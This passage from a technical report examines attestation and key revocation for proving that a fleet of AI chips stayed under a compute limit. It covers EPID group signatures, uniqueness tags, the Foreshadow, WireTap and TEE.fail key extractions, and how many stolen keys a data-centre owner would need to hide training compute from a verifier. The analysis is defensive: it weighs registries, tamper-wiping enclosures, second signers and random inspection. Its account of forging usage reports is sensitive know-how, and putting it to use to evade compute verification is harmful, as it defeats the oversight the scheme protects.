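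Making the groups smaller also limits the length of the list. Brickell and Li calculated that if a group has 10,000 members and the issuer revokes at most 2 per cent, the list has at most 200 entries. But the verifier learns which group a chip belongs to, so smaller groups give less privacy.

A hostile verifier that controlled the signature list could also use it to disable a whole fleet. If the fleet proof gave the verifier the chips' signatures directly, it could add all 20,000 to the list without learning which chips it had revoked. Brickell and Li require the revocation manager to see physical evidence against a signer before adding an entry. They also suggest that the manager publish the signature behind each entry if verifiers don't fully trust the manager. This would prove that a group member made the signature, but not that the member did anything wrong.

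### Revoking a whole group

The issuer can also revoke a group's public key, which disables every member at once. Intel's reasons for revoking a group include a leak of the issuing key, a critical flaw in the members' software and a signature list that has become too slow to use. Intel put a million processors of one type in each SGX group, so revoking even one group's key would be drastic.

| Method | What the issuer must have | Extra work per signature | Effect on old signatures |
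|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | the stolen secret | verifier: 1 exponentiation per entry | verifier can find those made with the key |
| Signature | one signature made with the stolen key | chip: 3 per entry; verifier: 2 per entry | none, because they lack proofs about the new entry |
| Group | the group's number | one comparison | verifier can reject all from the group |

Honest members of a revoked group need new keys. The 2007 paper suggests that a chip prove it is an unrevoked member of the old group and then join a new one. This works if the old group was revoked because its revocation list had grown too long. It doesn't work if the issuing key leaked, because a thief could use that key to create fake members of the old group and have them join the new one. Chips would then need another proof of identity, such as a factory certificate.

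None of the three methods helps if the issuer knows which chip is compromised but has neither its secret nor a signature, for example after an inspector finds a GPU with its casing cut open. The 2007 design handles this case with another list, separate from those for leaked secrets and signatures. When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a value of *K* computed with a base shared by all chips. The issuer can later put that value on the list, and other chips prove that it isn't theirs. The shared base lets a chip reuse part of its work, so each entry takes about two exponentiations, compared with six for a signature entry in that version.

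### A fixed base as a uniqueness tag

By default, a chip picks a new random base for each signature, according to Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Basenames*. The chip and the verifier can instead agree on a name and derive the base from it. A chip that signs twice with the same base produces the same *K* both times, so the verifier can link the two signatures without learning which chip made them.

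Privacy advocates disliked this option in DAA, but a threshold proof needs it. If every chip derives its base from the name of the quarter, *K* is a uniqueness tag. The chip in the example has the tag 9 in a quarter with base 2 and 13 in a quarter with base 3. The owner can't get a second tag by changing the secret, because the credential covers only one *f*. The manufacturer never learns *f*, so it can't compute the tags.

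The base has to come from a hash of the name, so that nobody knows how two bases are related. In the example, 3 is 2⁸ modulo 23, so anyone who knows this can raise the first tag to the eighth power, get the second tag, 13, and link the two quarters.

SGX used such tags. When a company registered with Intel's attestation service, it chose between linkable and unlinkable signatures. For linkable signatures, the service returned a pseudonym consisting of *B* and *K*, 64 bytes each. According to Intel's documentation, two signatures from one group with the same pseudonym came from the same private key.

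A fixed base also makes revocation faster. If all 20,000 reports have the same base, the verifier raises it to each leaked secret once and looks for the results among the tags. A list of 10,000 leaked secrets takes 10,000 exponentiations instead of 200 million. If someone identifies a forged signature made with the current quarter's base, the verifier can look for its tag directly, and the chips don't have to prove anything. Intel calls this a verifier blacklist. The blacklist entry stops working when the base changes the next quarter, and the stolen key then needs an entry on the signature list.

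The parties would have to control who can request signatures with the quarter's base. If a repair company could get such a signature from a GPU it was repairing, it would learn that GPU's tag and could look for that tag in the owner's proof.

### Foreshadow and Intel's response

Two research teams that had independently found the same flaw extracted EPID attestation keys from Intel processors (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018, *Foreshadow*). They used the keys to convince a remote verifier that a program was running inside a genuine enclave when it was running outside SGX, under their control.

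EPID's anonymity made the theft worse because a signature could have come from any member of a large group, so a verifier could not trace a forgery to the compromised machine. Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the extracted keys affected millions of devices. The theft was also unlikely to leave traces in ordinary log files.

In principle, Intel could have revoked a stolen key after seeing one forged signature, but only if someone recognised the signature as forged. With random bases, a thief could use one key to impersonate 10,000 machines and the verifier would see 10,000 unrelated signatures, whereas a fixed base would give them all the same tag. Linkable signatures are therefore much safer for a fleet proof, though a thief who used each stolen key only once per quarter would still go unnoticed.

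Intel replaced the attestation keys instead of searching for the stolen ones. Its update to the processors' internal code raised their security version number and gave each updated machine new keys. CERT/CC (2018), an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, also recommended new keys in case attackers had already taken the old ones. Hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, left part of the risk in place, so attestations from updated machines also showed whether it was on.

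New keys help only if verifiers stop accepting the old ones. Intel's service marked signatures from machines without the update as "group out of date" and let each company decide whether to trust them. A company that kept accepting these signatures, perhaps to avoid locking out customers, also accepted forgeries made with the old keys.

### Why Intel ended EPID attestation

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many products that used EPID were past the end of their support period, and that newer ones supported only EPID's successor, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Automata's software and zkDCAP both check DCAP quotes.

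Intel had decided several years earlier to leave EPID out of its newer server chips, starting with third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. It says it did so mainly because data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. According to Intel's guide to EPID's successor, some of these customers ran machines without internet access or did not want to leave trust decisions to another company.

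Those complaints were about how Intel ran EPID for SGX. A company had to register with Intel, download the signature list for the chip's group, and send each quote to Intel for checking. It couldn't check quotes itself because the signature in them was encrypted. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* adds that this gave Intel the means to censor particular applications. EPID's mathematics doesn't require this arrangement, since anyone with the group's public key and the revocation lists can check a signature. Intel published open-source software for doing so on other devices.

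Central checking had the advantage of preventing the use of old lists. If a chip proved its absence from an outdated signature list, the service reported a version mismatch and the company had to ask for a new quote. Under DCAP, each verifier has to make sure its lists are recent.

The successor also gave up anonymity. A DCAP quote normally comes with the certificate of one processor or server, which contains a serial number, a public key and an identifier for the machine. Anyone who sees two quotes can tell whether they came from the same machine. Identifying each machine also makes revocation simple. When Intel responded to the TEE.fail forgeries with new certificate revocation lists, no other chip had to prove anything new. Intel originally chose EPID to protect users' privacy, which matters more for a personal laptop than for a server in a cloud company's data center. An AI company hiding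 its fleet from a rival state has more reason to want anonymity than most cloud companies do.

### Could an AI chip sign this way?

EPID would need new signing code inside the chip, because Nvidia's GPUs sign with ECDSA on P-384 and EPID needs curves that support pairings. A signature takes four exponentiations, one of them on numbers of about 3,072 bits. The chip doesn't have to compute a pairing if it stores one value in advance, and Intel asks device makers for only 144 bytes of secure storage for the key. Speed hardly matters if the chip signs one report a quarter. Even with 10,000 entries on the signature list, a slow security processor taking 10 milliseconds per exponentiation would finish signing in about five minutes.

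A new design should not copy the 2010 parameters. Brickell and Li chose 256-bit curves for 128-bit security, but better attacks since 2016 have reduced the estimated security of such curves to roughly 100 bits. Larger curves would make the signatures somewhat longer.

The work outside the chip would become much simpler because the owner could give the signatures directly to the verifier, and no circuit would have to parse certificates or check P-384 signatures. The signatures from 20,000 chips total about 5 megabytes, and checking them should take about a minute on an ordinary processor if the signature list is empty. If each chip signed a Pedersen commitment to its counter, as it could in Cloudflare's scheme, the owner would need to prove only that the hidden total is below the limit.

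| For a fleet of 20,000 chips | Nvidia's present certificates | EPID-style signatures |
|---|---|---|
| P-384 checks inside the proof | about 80,000 | none |
| What the owner proves | certificates, status, tags and total | total |
| What the verifier checks | one short proof | 20,000 signatures and one short proof |
| Added by 10,000 revoked signatures | almost nothing | 400 million exponentiations |

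The last row shows the main weakness. At a tenth of a millisecond each, 400 million exponentiations would take one processor core about 11 hours, which is tolerable once a quarter. Chip makers could also avoid long signature lists by occasionally moving honest chips to a new group.

Replacing keys can let an owner enter the same chip twice in one quarter. After an update like the one for Foreshadow, a chip has a new secret and therefore a new tag. If the verifier accepts both the old group and the new one that quarter, the owner can enter an idle chip once before updating it and again afterward. The verifier could switch groups only at the start of a quarter, but a serious flaw might need fixing sooner. Alternatively, the chip could derive the secret for its tag from its fuses, so that the secret never changed. But a thief who obtained that secret could then compute the chip's tags forever,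 even after the chip received a new signing key.

An EPID group is also hard to audit. Whoever holds *γ* can create any number of software-only members, whose signatures look the same as those of real chips. Nvidia could do much the same with its certificate keys today, but a public registry of chip keys would let outsiders count the entries. An EPID issuer would have to publish something similar, such as the value of *K* that each chip supplied when joining. Owners would then have to prove that their chips were on that list, which would bring back a membership proof for every chip but not the certificate checks.

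Chips already in data centres might be able to join through a firmware update. A GPU could generate a secret, use its existing identity key to prove to the manufacturer that it is genuine, and receive a credential. The manufacturer would learn which GPU had joined but could not recognise its later signatures. The firmware would have to keep the secret from the GPU's owner, who has physical possession of the chip and the strongest motive to extract it.

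## Attestation keys stolen from working hardware

The Foreshadow attack of 2018 took attestation keys from Intel machines, and Intel then gave every updated machine new ones. In autumn 2025, researchers again took keys from Intel servers, and this time no update could stop others from doing the same.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

The first attack, WireTap, became public on 30 September 2025 and worked on SGX servers with an older type of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's own verification library accepted the quotes they forged with the key. They also used a forged quote to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them a secret seed meant only for genuine enclaves.

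The second attack, TEE.fail, followed on 28 October. It cost about the same, took about 15 minutes, and worked on newer servers and on TDX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took keys from servers that had all of Intel's updates and therefore its highest trust level, "UpToDate". One forged quote contained nonsensical software hashes and still verified at that level. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, and companies that relied on these processors had often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack them.

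Both attacks need physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used TEE.fail, but a good forgery would leave little evidence.

The key stolen in TEE.fail was the processor's certified key, which is normally used to authenticate the attestation key that Intel's quoting enclave generates. A thief who has it can generate unlimited attestation keys on any computer and authenticate them all under that one processor's certificate. If a fleet proof computed its uniqueness tags from attestation keys, the thief could pose as thousands of servers. Tying the tags to the processor's identity would prevent this, because all the false keys would produce the same tag.

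TEE.fail did less damage to AMD's servers. It recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key the processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

### AMD's root seed

In May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which AMD's chips derive their attestation keys (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the current form of protected virtual machines. It needs full control of the server's software, but no physical equipment. Another team obtained such secrets in 2021 by tampering with the hardware.

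AMD designed its attestation keys so that a firmware update would make a stolen key useless. Each chip contains a root seed, and firmware versions are numbered from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip derives the seed for each version by hashing:

seed₂₅₅ = root seed, and seedᵥ₋₁ = *H*(seedᵥ).

A thief who steals the seed for version 20 can hash it to get the seed for version 19, but cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. Once AMD releases version 21 and verifiers require it, the thief can no longer produce a key they will accept. Someone with the root seed, however, can compute the key for every version, including future ones, so updates don't help and a verifier would have to reject the chip itself.

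AMD replied in April 2026 that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a flaw AMD had disclosed in November 2021. No one published a working exploit until about four and a half years after that disclosure. AMD's reply does not address the main problem, which is that a seed extracted before an update remains useful after it.

The H100 has a similar weakness because its attestation key depends on a secret in its fuses. If someone extracted that secret from a GPU, new firmware would not restore trust in that GPU.

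### What happened to Nvidia's GPUs

Chuang and colleagues also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing without taking a key from a GPU. A customer who rents a confidential GPU uses it through a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU. The virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation report and sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU. The customer relies on the CPU's attestation as evidence that the virtual machine is genuine and that the GPU report belongs with it.

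The researchers used a stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's attestation. They then presented a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, without extracting the GPU's private key. Applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala, accepted both, although the workloads were running without protection.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported extracting an Nvidia GPU's own identity or attestation key. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a different attack, in which a malicious program on a workstation GPU gained access to other programs' memory and recovered a private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Those keys belonged to an encryption library running on the GPU, whereas the key that identifies an H100 is in its fuses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that some of the data describing messages between the CPU and GPU is unencrypted, which is also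 a much smaller problem than a stolen device key.

This is only mild reassurance, given how long AMD's seed survived before someone published an attack. But it affects how engineers should build a usage report. If the GPU signs its own counter, a stolen CPU key cannot change the count. The owner could still borrow a report from an idle GPU elsewhere, but the report would contain that GPU's uniqueness tag, which would appear twice if the GPU's real owner also included it in a proof. If software on the CPU collected and signed the counts, one stolen Intel key would be enough to invent them. Metering on the CPU may still look like a shortcut, because today's GPUs sign no counter.

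### Why the proof is still valid

The forged TEE.fail quote that passed Automata's verifier on a test network would also have passed in a zkVM. The zkVM proves that someone has a quote whose signatures lead back to Intel's root key, which is also true of a quote signed with a stolen key. A signature is computed from the message and the private key, so it is equally valid whether it was produced on a guarded server or an attacker's laptop.

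The revocation check is the main defence against a stolen key among the five conditions in a fleet proof, and it works only after the issuer learns of the theft. The uniqueness tag limits the thief to one report per chip in each period, but the thief can put any count in that report.

Zero-knowledge proofs also make key thefts harder to discover. An ordinary Intel quote includes the processor's certificate, so anyone who recognises a forged quote can tell Intel which certificate to revoke. The public TEE.fail bot made this easy, and Intel's new revocation lists came 12 days after the attack became public. In a fleet proof, the forged report and its certificate would be private inputs that nobody outside the company would see, so the manufacturer couldn't use them to identify which certificate to revoke.

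### The vendors' replies

Intel's public notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), covers three recent generations of Xeon server processors. In it, Intel repeats that its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Nvidia told reporters that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. This is an odd defence, because the researchers broke TDX.

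Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the processors' memory encryption with an update. Servers already in use will probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but many customers buy them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

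For ordinary cloud customers, the vendors have a reasonable case. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have to get equipment past these, attach it to a running server and get the results out, and several people would probably notice. The cloud provider itself has little reason to attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

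#### When the owner is the suspect

These arguments are much weaker for a limit on computing, because the verifier is checking the data centre's owner. The guards work for the owner, and its technicians can take a server out of service for a day and record the job as a repair. A cloud company that spied on its customers would lose them, but understating its own computing does them no harm.

An owner can also repeat the attack on every machine. A fleet of 20,000 GPUs, with eight per server, has 2,500 servers. At 15 minutes per server, one set of equipment could attack all their CPUs in about 26 days, not counting the time to take the servers offline. The owner would still need its technicians to keep quiet, so the risk of whistleblowers remains a deterrent. AMD's Milan chips lack that protection because someone could extract their seeds without opening a server.

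A government might obtain keys by legal order instead of theft. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses national security letters, which are American demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The United States issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secrets behind their processors' keys, in which case a government could demand those secrets. The author calls this speculative. Nvidia says it destroys its copies of each H100's private key, but a rival state could not confirm that.

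### Endorsements of ownership and location

Since no one can repair the processors already in use, most proposed defences add evidence about who controls a machine or where it is.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Evidence that the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's loaded endorsement keys | AMD, for registered cloud companies | a signing key that AMD issues for one company's machines |
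| Intel's platform ownership endorsements | the owner | the owner's signature on an identifier in Intel's certificate |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation | the organisation's certificate for a permanent chip identifier |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | the cloud company | a report from a security module in the same server |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several independent organisations | an entry in a shared registry |

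In Intel's version, each processor's certificate contains an identifier for the machine. The owner signs an endorsement listing that identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the quote's certificate. If the owner suspects a theft, it can reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier. The old endorsement then no longer applies to the machine, and a verifier that accepts only current endorsements will reject quotes made under the old identifier.

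Intel's scheme covers only SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to AMD and Arm processors. In tests, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds to verifying an Intel quote. The organisation publishes its own revocation list, so it can revoke a compromised machine without having to report the problem to the manufacturer and wait. Like a registry of identity keys, TEE Anchor relies on something permanent in the chip, so a security update doesn't require new certificates.

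Suppose an attacker buys a server, extracts its key at home and claims that the server is in a Google data centre. Under these schemes, the claim fails because the key is tied to the attacker's own processor, which Google has never endorsed.

An organisation's endorsement of a machine doesn't stop that organisation from extracting the machine's keys. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsed machines, and Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested party that both sides trust. In a check on a company's own fleet, the company would be endorsing its own machines, so it would not be disinterested.

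The endorsement would have to come from someone else. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members send people to confirm which provider controls a machine, comes closest to providing one. It is at an early stage, and visiting every processor does not scale well. Under a treaty, inspectors could do the same for AI chips and sign a certificate for each one, which would add one signature check per chip to the fleet proof. The circuit could keep these certificates private, so only the inspectors would learn which chip was at which site.

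An inspector's certificate only covers the machine's condition on the day of the visit, and the owner could extract the machine's key later. Inspectors would therefore also need to install safeguards, such as tamper-evident seals or cameras, and return to check them.

Every blockchain network that was affected by these attacks and published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so without waiting for such schemes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Chuang and colleagues describe the strictest form of this restriction as a list of individual processors in places known to be secure. Such a list is a key registry that also requires each processor to be in a secure place.

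### Leaked Android keys

There is more experience with revoking keys on Android phones, because their attestation keys leak and the leaks become public. People who have modified their phone's software use leaked keys to make it appear unmodified, so that banking apps and games will still run. They share the keys online, where Google can also find them. Google then adds the serial numbers of the keys' certificates to a public status list, and apps that check the list stop accepting the keys.

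Stolen attestation keys are easy to catch when they are shared. A company hiding its computing would have no reason to share its stolen keys, so they might never reach a revocation list. Google's record is therefore better evidence that revocation works on openly shared keys than that it would catch a company that keeps its stolen keys secret.

Many manufacturers installed the same attestation key in a large batch of older phones, as makers of USB login tokens do. When Google revokes a leaked key, every phone in the batch fails the check, including those that were never compromised.

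Google has been moving to remotely provisioned keys, which it made mandatory for new phones with Android 13. The factory no longer installs an attestation key. It reads a public key from each phone and sends it to Google, which adds it to a registry of genuine devices. The phone later generates its own attestation keys, which Google certifies on request for a short time (25 days in Yamamoto and colleagues' example).

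A stolen attestation key soon stops working, but someone who extracts the phone's permanent key can keep requesting new certificates until Google finds out and refuses. Google says it uses separate servers to recognise the phone and to certify its new keys, so that it cannot link an attestation key to a particular device. An AI-chip manufacturer could separate its servers in the same way to renew certificates every quarter without learning which chips a fleet proof covers, though the chips' owner would have to trust the manufacturer to keep the servers separate.

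## How much computing one stolen key could hide

An owner has 6,500 H100s and has agreed to keep their combined computing below 10²⁵ FLOP in each quarter. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, one chip does

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP.

About 3,250 such chips reach the limit. The whole fleet does 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the owner wants to prove that it did less than half of that.

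The verifier knows the size of the fleet, so the owner can't leave out the busy chips. But the owner can extract the key from a busy chip and use it to sign a count of zero. If the proof accepts only one report per chip, this hides 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.03 per cent of the 10²⁵ FLOP limit. The owner would need keys from about 3,250 chips, half the fleet, to bring the reported total below the limit. Moving work onto the chips with stolen keys and running them at full speed, which real training runs don't achieve, would reduce this to about 1,300 keys.

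Without uniqueness tags, the owner needs only one stolen key to sign 3,250 reports of zero computing. The owner could also submit one idle chip's honest report 3,250 times, without stealing a key.

### Three keys a thief could take

A thief who steals one chip's attestation key, which signs its usage reports, can put any count in that chip's reports. If the verifier requires newer firmware, a stolen H100 attestation key probably stops working, unless the thief also has the chip's fused secret.

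A thief can use the device identity key, like the Intel keys stolen in the TEE.fail attack, to certify any number of new attestation keys. The thief can give the new keys whatever firmware ID the verifier requires, so firmware updates don't stop this.

An issuer key, such as the one Nvidia's provisioner uses, certifies devices. A thief who has one can certify chips that don't exist, each with its own serial number and identity key.

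The table shows how many keys of each kind the owner needs to hide 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Stolen key | No tags | Tag tied to the attestation key | Tag tied to the device's certificate | Tag tied to the device, with a key registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | 1 | 3,250 | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| Device identity key | 1 | 1 | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| Issuer key | 1 | 1 | 1 | can't be done |

### What the tag must be tied to

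Counting attestation keys is a poor way to count chips, on Nvidia's GPUs and elsewhere, because one chip can have several. *SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted hardware, found that in most designs the platform has an identity key that signs attestation keys generated on demand. On AMD's servers, the signing key depends on the chip and its firmware versions, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

The tag *t* = *F*(*u*, *T*) therefore needs a separate secret *u*, which the circuit checks against a published or certified hash, *H*(*u*). The protection depends on who publishes or certifies that hash.

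If the chip writes its own tag into the signed report, a thief with the attestation key can put a different made-up tag in every report. This arrangement, the simplest for Nvidia's present certificates, therefore works only while the attestation keys are safe. If *H*(*u*) is in the attestation certificate, a thief with the device identity key can certify any number of new attestation keys, each with a new *u*. If *H*(*u*) is in the device identity certificate, which the provisioner signs, a thief with either of the chip's own keys can use only one tag per quarter.

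In general, the hash needs a signature from a key above any key whose theft the parties want to contain. The H100's identity certificate has no obvious place for *H*(*u*), so for chips already sold, the hash would probably have to go into a registry entry.

How much computing a stolen key could hide also depends on the number of tags per chip. In Bak's identity system, the operator decides how many slots, and so how many tags, each certificate gets. One slot suits voting, while three might suit a trader with several accounts. A fleet proof should allow only one, because with three, each stolen key could stand in for three busy chips, and the owner would need 1,084 keys instead of 3,250.

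### When only a registry limits the loss

Tags don't protect against a stolen issuer key, because each invented chip has its own tag and a genuine-looking certificate. Revocation doesn't help much either, since nobody knows which serial numbers to revoke.

This happened to website certificates in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Google found a false certificate that DigiNotar's systems had issued. The *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, said the certificate's serial number was not in DigiNotar's records, so nobody knew how many others existed. Investigators looked for them by watching the status queries that browsers sent to check unfamiliar certificates.

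DigiNotar also reversed how its status server worked. According to SANS, a security training organisation, such servers normally answer "good" for every certificate that is not on the revocation list. From 1 September, DigiNotar's server answered "revoked" for every certificate it had no record of. On a mailing list a few days later, Peter Gutmann argued that a list of valid certificates would have prevented the problem. Another participant doubted that anyone would build a status server that approved certificates it had no record of. Rublik (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, replied that some servers do base their answers on the revocation list.

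Reversing Nvidia's status server in the same way might not be enough for a fleet proof. In Nvidia's published sample, the authority that issued a certificate also certified the key that signs that certificate's status answers. If GPU certificates follow this pattern, a thief with the provisioner's key could certify their own status server and sign "good" answers for the invented chips. A browser would still contact the real server, but in a fleet proof the owner supplies the answers, so the circuit would receive only the false ones and accept them.

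The manufacturer could revoke the provisioner's certificate, but this would also disable every genuine chip the provisioner had certified. A key registry with an honest publisher avoids this problem because the thief can't add invented chips to it.

### Thefts that nobody reports

Revocation usually starts when a victim reports a loss, as when someone who loses a bank card calls the bank. In Bak's system, someone whose certificate has been stolen may find that the thief has already used its slot, and can complain to the operator. In a fleet of AI chips, the thief may be the chip's owner. The chip then keeps working, and nobody has a loss to report.

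Outsiders have little to notice, because the forged usage report stays inside the proof. A false website certificate, by contrast, is useful only if the thief shows it to someone, which is how Google found DigiNotar's. Two different signed counts for the same quarter would normally reveal a copied key, and here the real chip signs 3.08 × 10²¹ while the thief signs zero. But the owner has both reports and enters only the forged one into the proof, so the verifier sees 6,500 tags with no duplicates.

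A duplicate would appear if the owner used a key from someone else's working chip and that chip's owner also gave a proof. A careful thief would therefore use keys from its own chips or from scrapped chips that no longer report.

The chips could make such conflicts visible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes chips that send signed records of their activity to a server the verifier trusts, and that stop working until the server acknowledges the records. A chip could do this once a quarter with its tag and a commitment to its count. The acknowledgement would have to include that exact commitment. Otherwise, the owner could send the server the forged commitment and pass the reply back to the chip. The server would then hold the real commitment, so a proof containing a different one for the same tag would reveal the copied key. This would fail if the owner could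 also change the chip's firmware.

Someone may publish a method for extracting keys from a whole generation of chips. The manufacturer would then know that theft was possible, but not which keys had been stolen or who had them.

### A theft discovered later

Suppose that in March 2028 a technician tells the verifier that the owner extracted keys from certain chips a year earlier, and provides the chips' serial numbers. The manufacturer revokes their certificates. The verifier wants to know whether the four proofs from 2027 relied on those chips.

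#### Recomputing the old tags

Anyone who knows a chip's secret *u* can compute its tag for each past quarter and look for it in the old proofs. The verifier only needs to keep the tags, which take about 208 kilobytes a quarter at 32 bytes each. The owner doesn't need to store anything, or to cooperate if *u* has leaked.

How much privacy is lost depends on who keeps the secrets. If only the stolen chips' secrets are revealed, the verifier can track those chips from quarter to quarter but learns nothing about the others. A manufacturer that kept every *u* for this purpose could identify every chip in every proof, as with zkRevoke's tokens. If only the chips' owner has the secrets, the verifier has to get them from the company it suspects.

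A match shows that the chip was in the proof, but not whether its count was false. The verifier can still calculate the most computing that could be hidden. At full speed, an H100 does 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so ten suspect reports could hide at most 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.8 per cent of the 10²⁵ limit. The parties could allow for this by requiring a margin. If the owner has proved a total below 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total would be under the limit even if 12 reports were false.

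#### Requiring new proofs

The verifier can instead ask for a new proof over the old reports, using the updated revocation list. The new proof must have the same tags as the old one, or the owner could substitute other chips. The circuit must check that the certificates were unexpired in 2027 and are not on the 2028 revocation list, so that list must keep revoked certificates after they expire.

If a chip in the fleet is on the new list, the owner can't complete the proof without removing that chip's tag and admitting it. The verifier then learns how many chips were affected but not their serial numbers. But if the list has grown by only one entry, the verifier can tell which chip it was. A dishonest issuer could revoke a chip just to find out who owned it, much as a registry's publisher could by deleting a chip from the registry.

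This method requires far more record keeping. The owner must store every certificate, report, signature and secret for as long as the verifier may ask for a new proof. At perhaps 5 kilobytes per chip, that is only 33 megabytes a quarter, but the file describes exactly how the company used its fleet, so it would be very valuable to spies. Repeating the signature checks would take one GPU 18 to 37 days per quarter, based on scaling Bak's estimates. The owner could avoid most of this work if the original proof had included a commitment to each hidden serial number, since the new proof would then only need to show that those numbers are absent from the list.

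An owner with something to hide would be tempted to lose the records. Cankaya proposes a rule for a similar situation, in which a data centre's owner keeps its network traffic and gives the verifier only hashes of it. Under this rule, an owner who later can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. Cankaya adds that stored records make cheating riskier because the verifier can re-examine them later with better software, and a cheat can't know in advance what that software will check for.

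New proofs seem the better default between rivals because the manufacturer never needs to hold the chips' secrets. Recomputing tags is useful when a secret has already leaked.

### Keys that erase themselves

The key-wiping enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose would make 3,250 keys much harder to collect, because failed attempts would wipe some chips' keys. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, the owner would need about 3,600 attempts, and about 360 chips would lose their keys. Those chips, more than one in twenty of the fleet, would be unable to sign a report, and the owner would have to explain why. The enclosure does much less to prevent a small theft, because getting one key takes only one successful attempt.

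Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure that doesn't need a battery. The chip derives its key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall, so cutting the mesh changes the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. At the time of their report, four devices on the market had the highest physical security rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices are small security processors, and an enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out a lot of heat.

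An enclosure can't react to an attack that never touches it, such as the software-only extraction of AMD's root seed. *AMD SEV-SNP* attributes the attack's success to a chain of firmware flaws and finds no weakness in how the chip derives its keys. An owner using such an attack could take 3,250 keys with little more effort than one. The protection from uniqueness tags therefore depends on how hard the theft is to repeat.

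*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that need a licence to run, addresses the same problem. It aims to prevent the misuse of 10,000 or more chips, and recommends giving each chip different secrets so that scanning one does not unlock the rest. It also suggests putting many security blocks on each chip so that an attacker must extract more secrets. If ten blocks each had to sign the usage report, the owner would need 32,500 secrets. This would help against an owner who extracts secrets with a microscope, but not against one who exploits a software flaw shared by all ten blocks.

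### A second signer

A second device, from a different manufacturer, could also sign a statement about each chip's work. The owner would then have to steal 3,250 keys of each kind, using two different attacks. The circuit would have to check another signature and certificate chain for each chip, so the proof might take about twice as much computation.

The second device has to measure something itself, because if it signs whatever count the GPU gives it, a thief with the GPU's key can give it a false count. Petrie and Aarne suggest using power use as evidence, because it is difficult to falsify without altering the hardware.

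Power is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but that would be enough here. If the meter could detect only that a chip had understated its count by more than 20 per cent, the owner could no longer report zero for a busy chip. Even with the keys of all 6,500 GPUs, it could reduce the reported total only from 2 × 10²⁵ operations to 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is still well over the limit. The most it could perform and still pass is 1.25 × 10²⁵, so even an inaccurate meter would cut the possible excess from 100 per cent of the limit to 25 per cent.

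Petrie and Aarne also consider putting processors from three manufacturers in each device and accepting any answer that at least two of them give. A thief would then need two keys per chip. Requiring all three answers to match would protect better against theft, but any one manufacturer could then disable the chips by making its processor give a different answer.

### Random inspection

An inspector can check a few chips in person, and the owner won't know in advance which ones. Let *N* be the number of reports, *k* the number of false ones and *m* the number of inspections. The chance that the first inspection finds an honest report is (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it does, *N* − 1 reports remain, of which *N* − *k* − 1 are honest, so the chance for the next inspection is (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). The chance that all *m* inspections miss is the product

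P(miss) = (*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* − *m* + 1)/(*N* − *m* + 1).

When *m* is small compared with *N*, this is close to (1 − *k*/*N*)ᵐ. For a single false report, it is exactly 1 − *m*/*N*. The table gives the chance of missing every false report in the fleet of 6,500.

| False reports | Share of the limit hidden | 10 inspections | 60 inspections | 300 inspections |
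|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.4% |
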